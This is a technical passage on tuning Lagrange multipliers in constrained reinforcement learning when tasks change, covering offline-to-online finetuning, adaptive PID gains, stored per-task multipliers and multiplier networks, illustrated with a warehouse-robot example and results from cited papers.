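When the reward doubles, recomputing λ from current data can raise it before the measured cost changes, which none of the earlier methods that react only to measured cost can do. Suppose half the shifts have 20 bumps and half have 30, each earning what the reward curve allows, and τ = 1. Before the switch, the two kinds of shift are about equally good after the penalty, so m is 25 and λ is 4. When deliveries earn double, the 30-bump shifts become far better, so m rises to 30 and λ rises to 4.8. That is only a fifth of the way from 4 to 8, but it happens before the violation. Dual ascent would not yet have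 raised λ, because the average cost hasn't changed.

#### Batches that mix two tasks

If the task changes while a batch is being collected, the plain average c mixes the tasks in proportion to their episodes. The weighted average m can instead be close to the cost of the single best episode, because with τ = 1, an episode that is 10 units better after the penalty gets about 22,000 times the weight.

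If 20% of the shifts in a batch are on the slippery floor, the average cost is 40, but the old shifts earn the same reward with a quarter of the bumps, so m stays at 25 and λ is 6.4 instead of 10. When the new task gives more reward, the opposite happens, and a few new shifts can dominate m at once. After a switch to a task that gives less reward, m reflects the old task until the last old episode has left the batch.

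PPO collects a new batch for every update, so a mixture of old and new episodes affects only one value of λ, and an engineer who knows when the task changed can discard the old episodes. The problem lasts longer with SAC. SDLA computes λ from recent episodes, but SAC trains its policy and its estimates of future reward and cost on a store of past experience, which after a switch comes mostly from the old task. Even a perfect λ would then multiply an outdated prediction of where the bumps happen. Emptying the store would fix this, but it would also remove data that may still be useful.

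### Penalising before the limit is reached

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, a paper from the AAAI conference, also set the penalty from the current cost, and start it while the agent is still under its limit. They subtract a logarithmic barrier from the objective, which acts like a multiplier of

λ = 1/(τ × remaining margin), up to a maximum of τ.

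The margin is the limit minus the cost. The τ here is a separate setting from SDLA's. With τ = 5, the penalty per bump is 0.2 for a robot 1 bump under its limit, 4 for a robot 0.05 bumps under, and 5 for a robot at or over the limit.

The method kept the average cost under the limit on all four speed-limit tasks, while TRPO with dual ascent exceeded it on three. On HalfCheetah, where the limit was 450, the method's average cost was 432 and that of TRPO with dual ascent was 515. The method also gives the agent an extra reward for exploring near the limit, so this comparison doesn't isolate the barrier's effect.

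Yang and colleagues' test of generalisation uses new random seeds but keeps the same task. If the task changed, the barrier would have no accumulated value to correct, but its maximum could be too low. With τ = 5, the warehouse robot settles just under 25 bumps on its original task. When deliveries earn double, it needs a multiplier of 8, but the barrier can supply only 5, so the number of bumps rises to 64 and stays there.

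It would be easy to test all three methods directly, because each team used HalfCheetah with a speed limit, and Coursey and colleagues have already turned that setup into a sequence of changing tasks.

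## Moving from offline to online training with the wrong multiplier

A robot can start with offline reinforcement learning, using a fixed dataset of past behaviour, and then train online by driving through the warehouse and learning from the results. Moving from offline to online training leaves the reward, dynamics, cost and limit unchanged, so it isn't strictly a task switch. But the old multiplier can be further from the right one than after any task switch described so far.

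*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studied the move from offline to online training on ten simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 20. Its method, Marvel, first corrects the agent's offline estimates of future rewards and costs. It then adjusts the multiplier λ online with a PID controller whose gains change during training.

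### Why the offline multiplier is so large

In BallCircle, a simulated ball earns reward for moving in a circle. Offline training with the BEAR-lag algorithm left the multiplier λ at about 1,500, but online training needed only about 0.65. Chen and colleagues' brief explanation is that offline methods cannot accurately estimate a multiplier that matches the cost of the policy they produce.

The offline agent never observes the cost of its own behaviour, so it relies on a neural network that predicts future cost. Most steps in safety datasets have zero cost, and the network learns to predict very low costs for familiar actions. If its predictions are a thousandth of the true cost, λ has to be a thousand times as large to have the same effect on the policy.

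Alternatively, the predicted cost may have stayed above the limit. BEAR keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset, so a higher penalty may hardly change what the agent does. λ would then keep growing, as it did for the warehouse robot with the damaged wheel, and its value of 1,500 would mostly reflect the length of training.

The optimal multiplier depends on the training algorithm as well as the task. CPQ, the offline algorithm in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, has no λ to carry over. Instead, its policy learns only from actions whose predicted cost is below a threshold.

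Copying the offline λ of 1,500 into online training would stall learning. With the reward and cost weights scaled to add up to 1, reward would count for less than 0.1% of the objective, so the agent would do best by avoiding all cost. λ would then fall very slowly. Chen and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.0001 for λ, so under plain dual ascent an agent with no cost lowers λ by 0.002 per update. Reaching 0.65 would take about 750,000 updates, and their BallCircle runs last 500. They report no run that copied the offline value, so this is only a calculation.

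### Starting at zero or at a value found by hand

Starting λ at zero has the opposite problem, because with the same learning rate it cannot reach 0.65 until the agent has accumulated 6,500 units of cost above the limit. That is an average excess of 13 per update over the whole run.

Chen and colleagues compared starting the multiplier at zero with starting it at a good value they had found by experiment, 0.65 for BallCircle and 0.5 for CarRun. Both versions used plain dual ascent and the corrected predictions of reward and cost. The good value kept costs under control, while starting at zero led to large constraint violations and slower convergence.

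However, finding such a value by hand defeats much of the purpose, because each attempt is another online run that may break the limit. Chen and colleagues also note that no theory reliably predicts the value.

*Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) argues, by contrast, that λ needs no special starting value because it adapts anyway. But that paper deals with ordinary reinforcement learning, where there is no safety cost and λ enforces a constraint on finetuning. Temporarily violating that constraint may slow learning, but it doesn't cause physical damage.

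### PID gains that change during training

Instead of searching for a starting value, Marvel tries to correct λ quickly. It uses the PID rule of Stooke and colleagues with one addition, which is that the gains change after every update:

K_P ← K_P × (1 + 0.05 × (c̄ − d)/c̄)

K_I ← K_I × (1 + 0.05 × (c̄ − d)/c̄)

K_D ← K_D × (1 + 0.05 × σ/c̄)

Here c̄ is the average of recent smoothed costs, σ is their standard deviation and d is the limit. Each gain must stay between a tenth of its starting value and ten times it. If the average cost is 40 and the limit is 20, K_P and K_I grow by 2.5% per update and reach their maximum after 94 updates. Their growth slows as the average cost approaches the limit, and they shrink if it falls below the limit.

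The stored integral already includes K_I, so changing K_I affects only the amount that future violations add to it. This avoids the jump in λ that the ADRC pseudocode can cause when its gain changes.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, a PID controller with fixed gains held the average cost near the limit, but the cost fluctuated and often went far above it. The adaptive gains reduced these fluctuations. Changing the three coefficients from 0.05 to other values between 0.01 and 0.5 had little effect on the final results, and the same settings worked for all ten tasks.

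The rule could still cause trouble at a later task switch, because it lowers the gains much faster than it raises them. At an average cost of 2, K_P and K_I fall by 45% per update and reach their minimum after four updates. If the task then changes and the cost jumps to 100, the gains grow by only 4% per update and need 59 updates to return to their starting values. A robot that has been very safe would therefore be slow to raise its penalty just when it needs a higher one. The formula also divides by zero when the cost is exactly zero, so the code needs a special case.

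A different problem with K_D is that it can never fall. Chen and colleagues expect it to level off once the cost settles, but according to the formula it keeps growing until the cost stops fluctuating entirely or K_D reaches its maximum. They suggest studying whether to reset K_D when the environment changes.

The published gains are also hard to reconcile with the published results. K_P starts at 0.0001 and K_I at 0.00001. Even if the cost stayed at 100 for 20 updates, λ would rise to only about 0.04, yet Marvel came close to its best performance in BallCircle within 20 updates. The code may update λ more often than the paper describes or scale the cost differently. If it does neither, something other than λ must have kept the cost down. The code is worth checking before copying these gains.

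### Why a good multiplier was not enough

An online agent of this kind chooses actions that maximise predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost. If the predictions rank actions wrongly, changing λ may not help.

Suppose the warehouse robot can take a fast aisle, which earns 10 and causes one bump, or a slow aisle, which earns 6 and causes none. With correct predictions, it takes the fast aisle whenever λ is below 4. But if offline training has taught it that the fast aisle earns 4 and causes three bumps, it will take the slow aisle at every λ, including zero.

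Such errors are partly by design in offline algorithms. An agent that can't test unfamiliar actions might overestimate how good they are, so the algorithms add a penalty that raises the estimated cost of these actions. The penalty protects the agent offline but discourages it from exploring once it trains online.

Chen and colleagues measured the errors by calculating the rank correlation between the predicted ranking of actions and the ranking from simulated episodes. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

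| Task and starting points | Reward, before correction | Reward, after | Cost, before correction | Cost, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle, from the dataset | −0.39 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| BallCircle, random | −0.24 | 0.57 | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| CarRun, from the dataset | −0.51 | 0.83 | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| CarRun, random | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.24 | 0.13 |

Before the correction, most of the correlations were negative, so the offline predictions tended to rank good actions below bad ones. Marvel corrects them with a step called value pre-alignment. It keeps the offline policy fixed and retrains the two prediction networks on the same dataset, without the penalty for unfamiliar actions. The reward network learns to match

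r + γ × (Q(s′, a′) − α log π₀(a′|s′)),

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount on later rewards and Q(s′, a′) is the network's own prediction for the next step. The last term adds a bonus in situations where the offline policy π₀ is unsure what to do. The cost network learns in the same way, with a smaller α.

The correction works well for situations in the dataset but much less well elsewhere. In CarRun, the corrected reward predictions for random starting points were no better than chance. Chen and colleagues also found that the corrected networks tended to be too optimistic about unfamiliar actions. This encourages useful exploration but raises costs, so the choice of λ matters more.

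The Marvel paper tests the method's two parts separately. With corrected predictions and plain dual ascent, the agent took much longer to bring its cost down. With adaptive PID and uncorrected predictions, it struggled to improve at all, much like an agent with neither part. Starting from a hand-picked λ without corrected predictions worked better than starting from zero, but not as well as Marvel.

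The reward and cost networks both needed the correction. In BallCircle, the full method reached a final reward of 603.9. Correcting only the reward network gave 364.7, and correcting only the cost network gave 64.1. Starting the correction from newly initialised networks gave a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51.0, so the offline predictions were a useful starting point despite their errors.

### Results and the remaining cost spike

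The table compares Marvel with online training from scratch and with a naive warm start, which copies the offline policy and both prediction networks unchanged. Each cell gives reward, then cost. "Early" means after a fifth of the online training, which is 100 updates for the first four tasks and 800 for the last two.

| Task | Offline policy | Marvel, early | Marvel, end | Naive warm start, early | Naive warm start, end | From scratch, early | From scratch, end |
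|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0 / 11.0 | 580.3 / 19.2 | 603.9 / 19.8 | 54.7 / 0.0 | 176.6 / 18.5 | 170.8 / 88.9 | 241.7 / 10.9 |
| BallRun | 262.0 / 3.0 | 276.0 / 5.8 | 306.6 / 5.5 | 346.3 / 22.1 | 132.2 / 23.0 | 1,055.9 / 75.4 | 315.2 / 5.6 |
| CarCircle | 265.0 / 14.0 | 330.6 / 18.8 | 341.3 / 19.5 | 73.2 / 71.1 | 141.6 / 24.1 | 49.1 / 16.4 | 115.2 / 12.7 |
| CarRun | 544.0 / 72.0 | 537.9 / 17.0 | 547.5 / 18.2 | 383.9 / 64.4 | 391.4 / 16.9 | 337.1 / 74.3 | 293.5 / 7.2 |
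| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 113.0 / 17.0 | 1,343.6 / 19.2 | 1,544.8 / 20.0 | 1,695.9 / 180.5 | 974.1 / 15.4 | 39.3 / 0.0 | 1,074.3 / 28.8 |

Marvel kept its cost within the limit at both checkpoints on all six tasks. The naive warm start became so cautious in BallCircle that it lost two thirds of its offline reward, and in HalfCheetah its cost reached nine times the limit.

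The paper's main text says that every comparison method used adaptive PID, but an appendix says that the naive warm start did not. If the appendix is right, the table can't show how much of Marvel's advantage comes from its controller.

Marvel's results are also uneven. In BallRun, training from scratch ended with slightly more reward than Marvel. In AntCircle, Marvel's final reward was only 5.6, while a decision transformer, a larger offline model, earned 221.6 but incurred a cost of 54.7. Chen and colleagues report that Marvel barely improved in AntRun and suggest that it may need to explore more.

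Finetuning can still begin with a cost spike. A short burst can end before the table's first checkpoint, which comes after 100 updates of three episodes each, or about 300 episodes. When Chen and colleagues used BEAR-lag for the offline stage in CarRun, Marvel's cost was still 60 at that checkpoint, three times the limit, and later fell to 19.2.

The spike is hard to avoid because the corrected predictions encourage exploration and the controller can respond only after it measures a violation. Starting the integral at a good λ would probably help. Marvel's algorithm takes that starting value as an input, but Chen and colleagues tested good starting values only with plain dual ascent. Even the right λ wouldn't prevent violations caused by wrong predictions about unfamiliar actions.

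Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, cite the multiplier mismatch but handle the switch differently. They train a new online policy from scratch and keep the offline policy as a guide that can take over early in an episode. λ starts at 0.001, can't exceed 5, and rises slowly. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it takes at least about 10,000 of the 100,000 training iterations to increase by 1.

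In the meantime, a budget rule provides some protection. At each step, the agent subtracts the cost so far from the episode's limit of 30 to get the remaining budget. It follows the guide if the guide's predicted remaining cost is within that budget and not much higher than the new policy's. Otherwise, it follows the new policy if that policy's predicted cost is within the budget. If neither is, it takes the action with the lower predicted cost. The agent can therefore switch between the guide and the new policy within an episode, whereas λ changes only after training has measured the cost.

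Yu and colleagues tested the method on robot hands that pass or throw a ball while limiting how far their index-finger joints bend. With the budget rule, the agent met the limit earlier and lost no reward. The rule is inactive for the first 2,000 iterations, while its cost predictor learns. They did not compare the method with Marvel.

### Learning a starting multiplier from earlier tasks

An engineer who expects many related tasks could learn a starting λ from the earlier ones. The clearest examples come from outside reinforcement learning.

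Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) used meta-learning to train classifiers that have to treat two groups of people similarly (*A Primal-Dual Subgradient Approach for Fair Meta Learning*). Meta-learning searches for a starting point from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps. In one dataset, for each task, the model learns from a few examples to predict whether people in a particular country earn more than $50,000. The constraint limits how strongly the prediction depends on gender.

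Each task starts from a shared model θ and a shared multiplier λ₀ and updates both ten times. The method then evaluates the adapted models θ′ on new examples and chooses θ to minimise

Σ f(θ′) + λ₀ Σ g(θ′),

where f is a task's prediction error, g is the amount by which its unfairness exceeds the limit, and the sums run over all tasks in the batch. The shared multiplier changes by dual ascent:

λ₀ ← max(0, λ₀ + β Σ g(θ′)).

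If the adapted models still exceed their unfairness limits in total, the next tasks start with a higher multiplier. The rule adds up the violations, so tasks below their limit can partly offset tasks above theirs.

With the fewest examples per task, the method's income predictions were 78.2% accurate, and the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 0.026. A similar method with one fixed multiplier, chosen by trying many values, was 59.7% accurate, with a difference of 0.146. Without a fairness constraint, the figures were 82.1% and 0.227. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the learned start, because the first method also adjusts the multiplier within each task.

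Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Lagrangian Relaxation for Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, study a simpler version for planning problems such as delivery routes. Multipliers there turn constraints that link several vehicles into penalties, which splits a large problem into smaller ones. Le and colleagues look for a single starting value φ that minimises the expected squared distance to the optimal multiplier of each new problem:

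average of (φ − λ*)².

They use the squared distance between φ and the optimal multipliers because the standard bound on the solver's number of steps grows with it. The best φ is the mean of the optimal multipliers, and estimating that mean from N past problems adds a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

This guarantee doesn't mean that φ will be close to the next task's λ*. The four versions of the warehouse task have optimal multipliers of 4, 8, 2 and 10. Their mean is 6, which is typically about 3 away from the next task's optimum, however many past tasks the engineer has seen. Le and colleagues assume that new problems come from the same distribution as the old ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover an unusual task switch.

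Squared distance is also a questionable target for safety, because it treats a λ that is too low the same as one that is too high. If being one unit too low is nine times as bad as being one unit too high, the best starting value is the 90th percentile of past optimal multipliers, which is 10 in the warehouse example. As the two-variable model showed, a high start helps little unless the controller also damps the oscillations.

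A predictor that uses information about the task could do better than any single value. If deliveries earn p times the original reward, driving causes k times as many bumps and the limit is d, the warehouse robot's optimal multiplier is

λ* = 20p/√(kd).

A network trained on enough past tasks could learn this relationship and predict a multiplier of 8 when the reward doubles and 2 when the floor becomes slippery. *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks* (2019) uses this approach in model predictive control, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan a machine's next moves. One network predicts the plan, and another predicts the optimal multipliers from the problem's parameters. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) similarly predicts a starting multiplier from the state of a wireless network.

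No method in constrained reinforcement learning seems to learn the starting λ itself. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn a starting policy and a learning rate from earlier tasks. Their underlying algorithm has no multiplier, because it improves reward while the agent meets its limits and reduces cost when it doesn't. *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (2023) and *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) also focus on adapting a policy to new constrained tasks.

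*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) comes closer, but it learns the multiplier's learning rate instead of its starting value. When the agent faced a limit it could not meet, the learned rate quickly fell towards zero, and the agent still earned a reasonable return. The lower rate would also reduce windup, but if it stayed near zero, λ could hardly adapt to a later task.

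Learning a starting λ requires knowing the optimal multipliers of past tasks, and finding them with fixed multipliers, as Spoor and colleagues did, takes many training runs. The wireless method takes less computation because it lets λ rise and fall under dual ascent and averages it over time. This also works in the two-variable model, where the average of λ over its first full swing after the switch to task B is about 1.70, almost exactly the optimal value.

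## Separate multipliers for separate tasks

The simplest way to give each task its own multiplier is to store the value of λ that worked for that task and reload it when the agent returns. The agent then doesn't need a predicted starting value. Another way is to train a network that outputs λ from the agent's situation or goal. A third is to keep adjusting λ after training ends, while the policy's weights stay fixed.

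### Storing one λ per task

The engineer keeps a table with one value of λ per task. Dual ascent updates only the current task's value. When the task changes, the training code saves that value and loads the one for the new task.

Suppose the robot in the two-variable model alternates between task A, where λ* is 0.7, and task B, where λ* is 1.7, and stays in each until the oscillations die out. If λ carries over between tasks, each switch to B adds about 69 to the total over-limit cost, and each switch back adds about 48. With stored multipliers, only the first visit to each task causes violations, because on later visits the robot starts exactly at its limit with the right λ.

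Saving an average of λ is safer than saving its latest value. If the robot leaves task B after 315 steps, λ is at 2.55 instead of 1.7. Loading 2.55 on the next visit gives a total of about 50, because the oscillation resumes where it stopped. Averaging λ over a full oscillation, about 630 steps, avoids this.

Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2024), in *Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, give each task its own multipliers, but they train on all the tasks together. Their agent maximises its average return over N tasks while keeping the return Vᵢ in each task i between a lower bound ℓᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ. Each bound has a multiplier:

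λᵢ ← λᵢ − η(Vᵢ − ℓᵢ)

νᵢ ← νᵢ + η(Vᵢ − uᵢ)

Both stay between zero and a cap. λᵢ grows while the return in task i is too low, and νᵢ grows while it is too high. The policy then maximises the sum of the returns, with task i weighted by 1/N + λᵢ − νᵢ. (The paper's algorithm for exact gradients starts the νᵢ update from λᵢ, which looks like a misprint. The version for sampled data matches the rule above.)

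The team tested the method on three mazes with the same layout but different rewards. Reaching the goal earns 10 in the first maze, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third, and each maze has a different low-penalty bridge. An agent that maximises the average return uses the third maze's low-penalty bridge and does badly in the other two. With lower bounds of 5, 50 and 500 on the returns, it switches to a fourth bridge, which is acceptable in all three.

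This method differs considerably from storing a penalty for each task and recalling it. The bounds apply to the same returns that the agent maximises, so a warehouse robot could satisfy them all and still hit shelves, unless its reward already penalises collisions. The method also learns a single policy that doesn't take the current task as an input, so a task switch after training doesn't change how the agent acts. This policy must satisfy every task's bounds at once, which may be impossible if the tasks conflict.

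Multipliers learned this way may not suit each task on its own. Suppose the robot in the two-variable model must use one speed for both tasks A and B, and training averages the two penalised rewards. The two multipliers then need to average 1.2. If they start equal, both settle at 1.2, because the robot exceeds the limit by the same amount in both tasks. If the robot later trains on task B alone, the stored multiplier is 0.5 too low. The total over-limit cost is then still about 34, half as much as if it had carried over task A's own multiplier.

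### When the stored value is wrong

A stored λ suits the policy the agent had when it learned that value. If all tasks share one neural network, later training on other tasks changes the policy. Suppose the warehouse robot learns a better way of driving during another task, and its best attainable return on the original task rises from 40√C to 60√C. The multiplier needed to hold it to 25 bumps per shift then rises from 4 to 6. With the stored value of 4, it trains towards 56 bumps per shift.

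Forgetting can make the stored λ too high. If the best return the robot can still reach falls to 20√C, it needs a λ of only 2, and the stored value of 4 pushes it towards 6 bumps and very slow driving. Forgetting of this kind is common. In Coursey and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs, PPO-Lagrangian lost 28% of its improvement on a task before returning to it. If the robot instead forgets how to avoid shelves, its bumps rise sharply on the first shift, and no stored λ can prevent that.

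A task the agent has never seen has no entry in the table. Copying the current λ into the new entry is a reasonable default, because carrying it over never caused more total violation than starting at zero in the two-variable model. A learned starting value could do better if the new task resembles earlier ones.

A wrong task label can be worse than having no table of multipliers. Suppose deliveries start to earn double, which requires a multiplier of 8, but the software labels the change as the slippery-floor task and loads that task's multiplier of 2. While λ stays at 2, the robot trains towards 400 bumps per shift. If it had kept its old λ of 4, it would have trained towards 100.

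The mistake also corrupts the table, because the software saves λ under the slippery-floor label after dual ascent has gradually raised it from 2 to 8. The next time the floor really is slippery, the robot starts with a λ of 8 when it needs 2, and it trains towards a quarter of the return it could have had, with fewer than two bumps. To limit the first error, the software could load the larger of the stored and current values, though this would reduce reward somewhat. To limit the second, it could wait to save λ until the label is certain enough.

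### Learning λ as a function of the state or goal

A network that outputs λ can cover situations that a table doesn't list. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained a network to output a multiplier λ(s) for each state s, assuming that similar states need similar multipliers. Their robots had to complete a task with as little effort as possible. The constraint is a minimum on reward, so λ weights the reward and rises when the robot falls short of that minimum.

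They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot called Minitaur, which had to walk at 0.5 metres per second or faster while using little power. With a single multiplier, the robot swung between walking too slowly and too fast during training. With λ(s), it stayed closer to the target and used slightly less power.

To handle several target speeds, Bohez and colleagues gave the policy and the multiplier network the target z as an extra input, so the multiplier became λ(s, z). They trained one policy on targets between 0 and 0.5 metres per second and separate policies for individual targets. The penalty in the table is average power in watts, plus an extra term when the legs hit the body.

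| Target speed (m/s) | Separate policies: speed | Separate policies: penalty | Shared policy: speed | Shared policy: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 127 | 0.10 | 142 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 107 | 0.24 | 175 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 90 | 0.32 | 188 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 133 | 0.45 | 253 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 143 | 0.55 | 361 |
| 0.6 (not in training) | not tested | not tested | 0.56 | 774 |

Within the training range, the shared policy met every target, so a switch from 0.2 to 0.4 needs no new training and causes no dual lag. But at 0.5, its penalty was two and a half times that of a policy trained for that speed alone. At 0.6, a target not used in training, it fell below the minimum speed and its penalty more than doubled.

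The multiplier network is probably not the main reason for this failure. A policy trained with a fixed penalty weight also missed the 0.6 target by 0.07, and its penalty rose from 594 to 771. Bohez and colleagues point to the robot's gait. The robot speeds up by taking longer steps, and beyond the trained range its legs begin to collide. A perfect λ for the new target would not have helped, because λ affects the policy only during training.

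Bohez and colleagues also started λ at its maximum, so the agent learned to meet the constraint first. They used the same method on a real robot arm that had to reach for targets while keeping a cube visible to a camera 95% of the time. For about the first 200 training steps, nearly all the weight was on visibility. The weights later settled at about 20% on visibility and 80% on reaching. Starting λ high is a cautious way to begin an unfamiliar task, but the cube may still leave the camera's view while the arm learns.

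#### Why multiplier networks oscillate

A multiplier network can be less stable than a single λ. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, identify two reasons. (This is a different team from those behind the leaky integral and ADRC.)

First, changing the network's output for one state also changes it for similar states. Suppose the warehouse robot keeps hitting shelves in a narrow aisle. Gradient ascent raises λ for the aisle by 1, but because the network shares its weights between states, it may also raise λ by 0.5 for the open floor nearby, where the robot has hit nothing. The robot then becomes too cautious on the open floor.

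The network can also forget penalties that are still needed. Once the robot avoids the aisle, its recent data no longer include the aisle. Training lowers λ for the safe places the robot now visits, and this can lower λ for the aisle too. The robot then goes back and hits the shelves again. A task switch could make this worse because it can change which states the robot visits much more abruptly. A table of stored multipliers doesn't have this problem because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged.

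The team's method, ALaM, has two remedies. It adds a quadratic penalty, so the effective multiplier in a state becomes

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

where F(s) is the predicted future cost from that state and ρ is the strength of the penalty. Like the proportional term in PID control, ρF(s) reacts before λ(s) has changed. ALaM raises ρ by 1% whenever violations are too large, up to a maximum of 5, and never lowers it. After a task switch, the agent would therefore keep the strong immediate response that it built up earlier.

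ALaM also replaces gradient ascent with regression. It computes the effective multiplier above for each state in a batch and trains the network to output those values. In the warehouse, the target for the aisle goes up by 1 and the target for the open floor does not change, so the regression corrects any unwanted increase in the open floor's multiplier.

This works only if the targets stay fixed for several training steps. On the first step, the gap between target and output is ρF(s), so regression moves the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent. The two methods differ only from the second step on. ALaM takes five steps per cycle, but its printed formula calculates the target from the network's current output. If the code recalculated the target at every step, regression would be gradient ascent with a different step size, except in states where the target is zero. An implementation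 should therefore compute the targets once per cycle.

Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM with SAC on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five random seeds. ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost, while a single multiplier and an ordinary multiplier network oscillated strongly. A version of ALaM that used gradient ascent instead of regression oscillated more than ALaM itself.

ALaM's learned multipliers made physical sense. As a robot sped up, λ rose around obstacles, where the robot needed more room to brake. The ordinary network gave almost every location a high λ at high speed. ALaM's multipliers remained sensible at extreme speeds that were rare in training, but the team didn't change the task. If a change doesn't show up in the network's inputs, as with a slippery floor that looks dry, the network will output the old λ until it learns a new one.

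### Giving λ to the policy as an input

In all the designs so far, a new λ changes behaviour only after the policy has trained with it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* removes this delay by making λ an input to the policy. During training, the method draws many random values of λ and rewards the agent according to the current value, so that one policy learns a suitable behaviour for each λ. After training, the weights stay fixed. λ starts at zero, the agent acts for a set number of steps, and dual ascent then adjusts λ using the measured result.

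The paper compares this with ordinary primal-dual training in a small example, where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places. The agent should move to the first place and stay there once that place's multiplier exceeds both 1 and the other multiplier. With λ as an input, the agent switched in the same round that this multiplier crossed 1. With primal-dual training, the multiplier crossed 1 near round 382,000, but the agent's behaviour didn't change until about round 390,000. The round counts aren't directly comparable because the primal-dual run also used a multiplier step size 200 times smaller, but only that run had to relearn the policy.

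In a larger test with four areas, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs. The theory guarantees that the long-run average will meet the requirements and that the agent will lose at most ηB²/2 in reward, where η is the multiplier's step size and B is the largest possible deviation from a requirement in one step. A larger step size makes λ respond faster but weakens the guarantee on reward.

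These tests don't change the task, but the warehouse robot example can show the effect of changing it. Suppose the robot's policy is fixed, takes λ as an input, and is optimal for the original task at every λ. The table compares the λ this robot needs after each change with the λ a fully retrained robot needs.

| Change to the task | λ* for a retrained robot | λ needed by the fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
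| None | 4 | 4 |
| Deliveries earn twice the reward | 8 | 4 |
| Slippery floor | 2 | 8 |
| Owner cuts the limit from 25 to 4 | 10 | 10 |

When deliveries earn double, the fixed policy doesn't learn to drive faster, so it stays at 25 bumps and the penalty doesn't need to rise. Its current speed is still the best it can do within the limit.

With the fixed policy, the robot drives on the slippery floor as if the floor were dry. It has to drive in a style that would cause only 6.25 bumps on a dry floor, which takes a λ of 8. A retrained robot accounts for the extra bumps and needs a λ of only 2. If an engineer saved the 8 and later loaded it into a retrained robot, the robot would train towards fewer than two bumps. A saved multiplier is therefore useful only with the policy that produced it.

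The fixed policy also recovers quickly. With a step size of 0.05, one shift with 100 bumps on the slippery floor raises λ from 4 to 7.75, and the next shift has about 27 bumps. The total number of bumps over the limit is close to the minimum of (8 − 4)/0.05 = 80, and 75 of them happen in the first shift. Most of the remaining violation happens before the agent has any evidence that the task has changed.

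This speed depends on the policy having trained with the values of λ it later needs. If training covered only values up to 5, the robot might behave unpredictably at 8. Earlier methods drew the training values uniformly from a range. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* instead runs dual ascent periodically during training and reuses the values that λ passes through. The policy therefore trains with realistic multipliers, but a very unusual task could still push λ outside the range seen in training.

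Another option is to give the policy the cost limit itself. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, notes that one such method, constraint-conditioned policy optimization, doesn't use measurements to make corrections after deployment. A robot trained this way could respond to a lower limit before its first shift. On a slippery floor, however, it would keep causing 100 bumps, because its limit hasn't changed and nothing adjusts its behaviour.

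Storing λ is less useful when it never settles. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a team of agents divides up areas to visit, and the method makes λ cycle so that the agents keep changing policies. If λ settled at its optimum, the agents might choose a policy that neglects some areas. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) points out that λ converges exactly only if its step size shrinks over time. With a fixed step size, it stays near the optimum without settling there. A fixed step size is better for changing tasks, because a multiplier whose steps have become tiny can hardly respond to a switch.

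### Adjusting λ between episodes of a new task

The in-context agent in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* also keeps its weights fixed, but its policy never trains with different values of λ. Instead, the agent weights each action the policy proposes by e^(−λ × predicted cost).

Suppose the policy would choose a fast aisle with probability 60% and a slow aisle with probability 40%, and their predicted costs are 1 and 0. At λ = 2, the probability of choosing the fast aisle falls to 17%. If both aisles had the same predicted cost, λ would not change these probabilities. The paper proves that, for a given history, raising λ never increases the average predicted cost of the next action.

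The actual cost can still rise, because the prediction covers only the next step. If the fast aisle is clear at the entrance but leads to crowded shelves, λ won't discourage the robot from entering. A policy trained with λ as an input can learn to avoid the whole aisle, since its training accounts for later costs.

The update after each episode is:

λ_new = λ_old + λ_max × (episode cost − budget)/B_max

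λ stays between zero and the cap λ_max, and B_max is the largest budget used in that environment. For HalfCheetah, λ_max is 10 and B_max is 15. With a budget of 5, a first episode with a cost of 12.5 raises λ from zero to 5, and a second episode with no cost lowers it to 1.7. The cap limits windup, since at this budget three cost-free episodes would bring λ from 10 back to zero.

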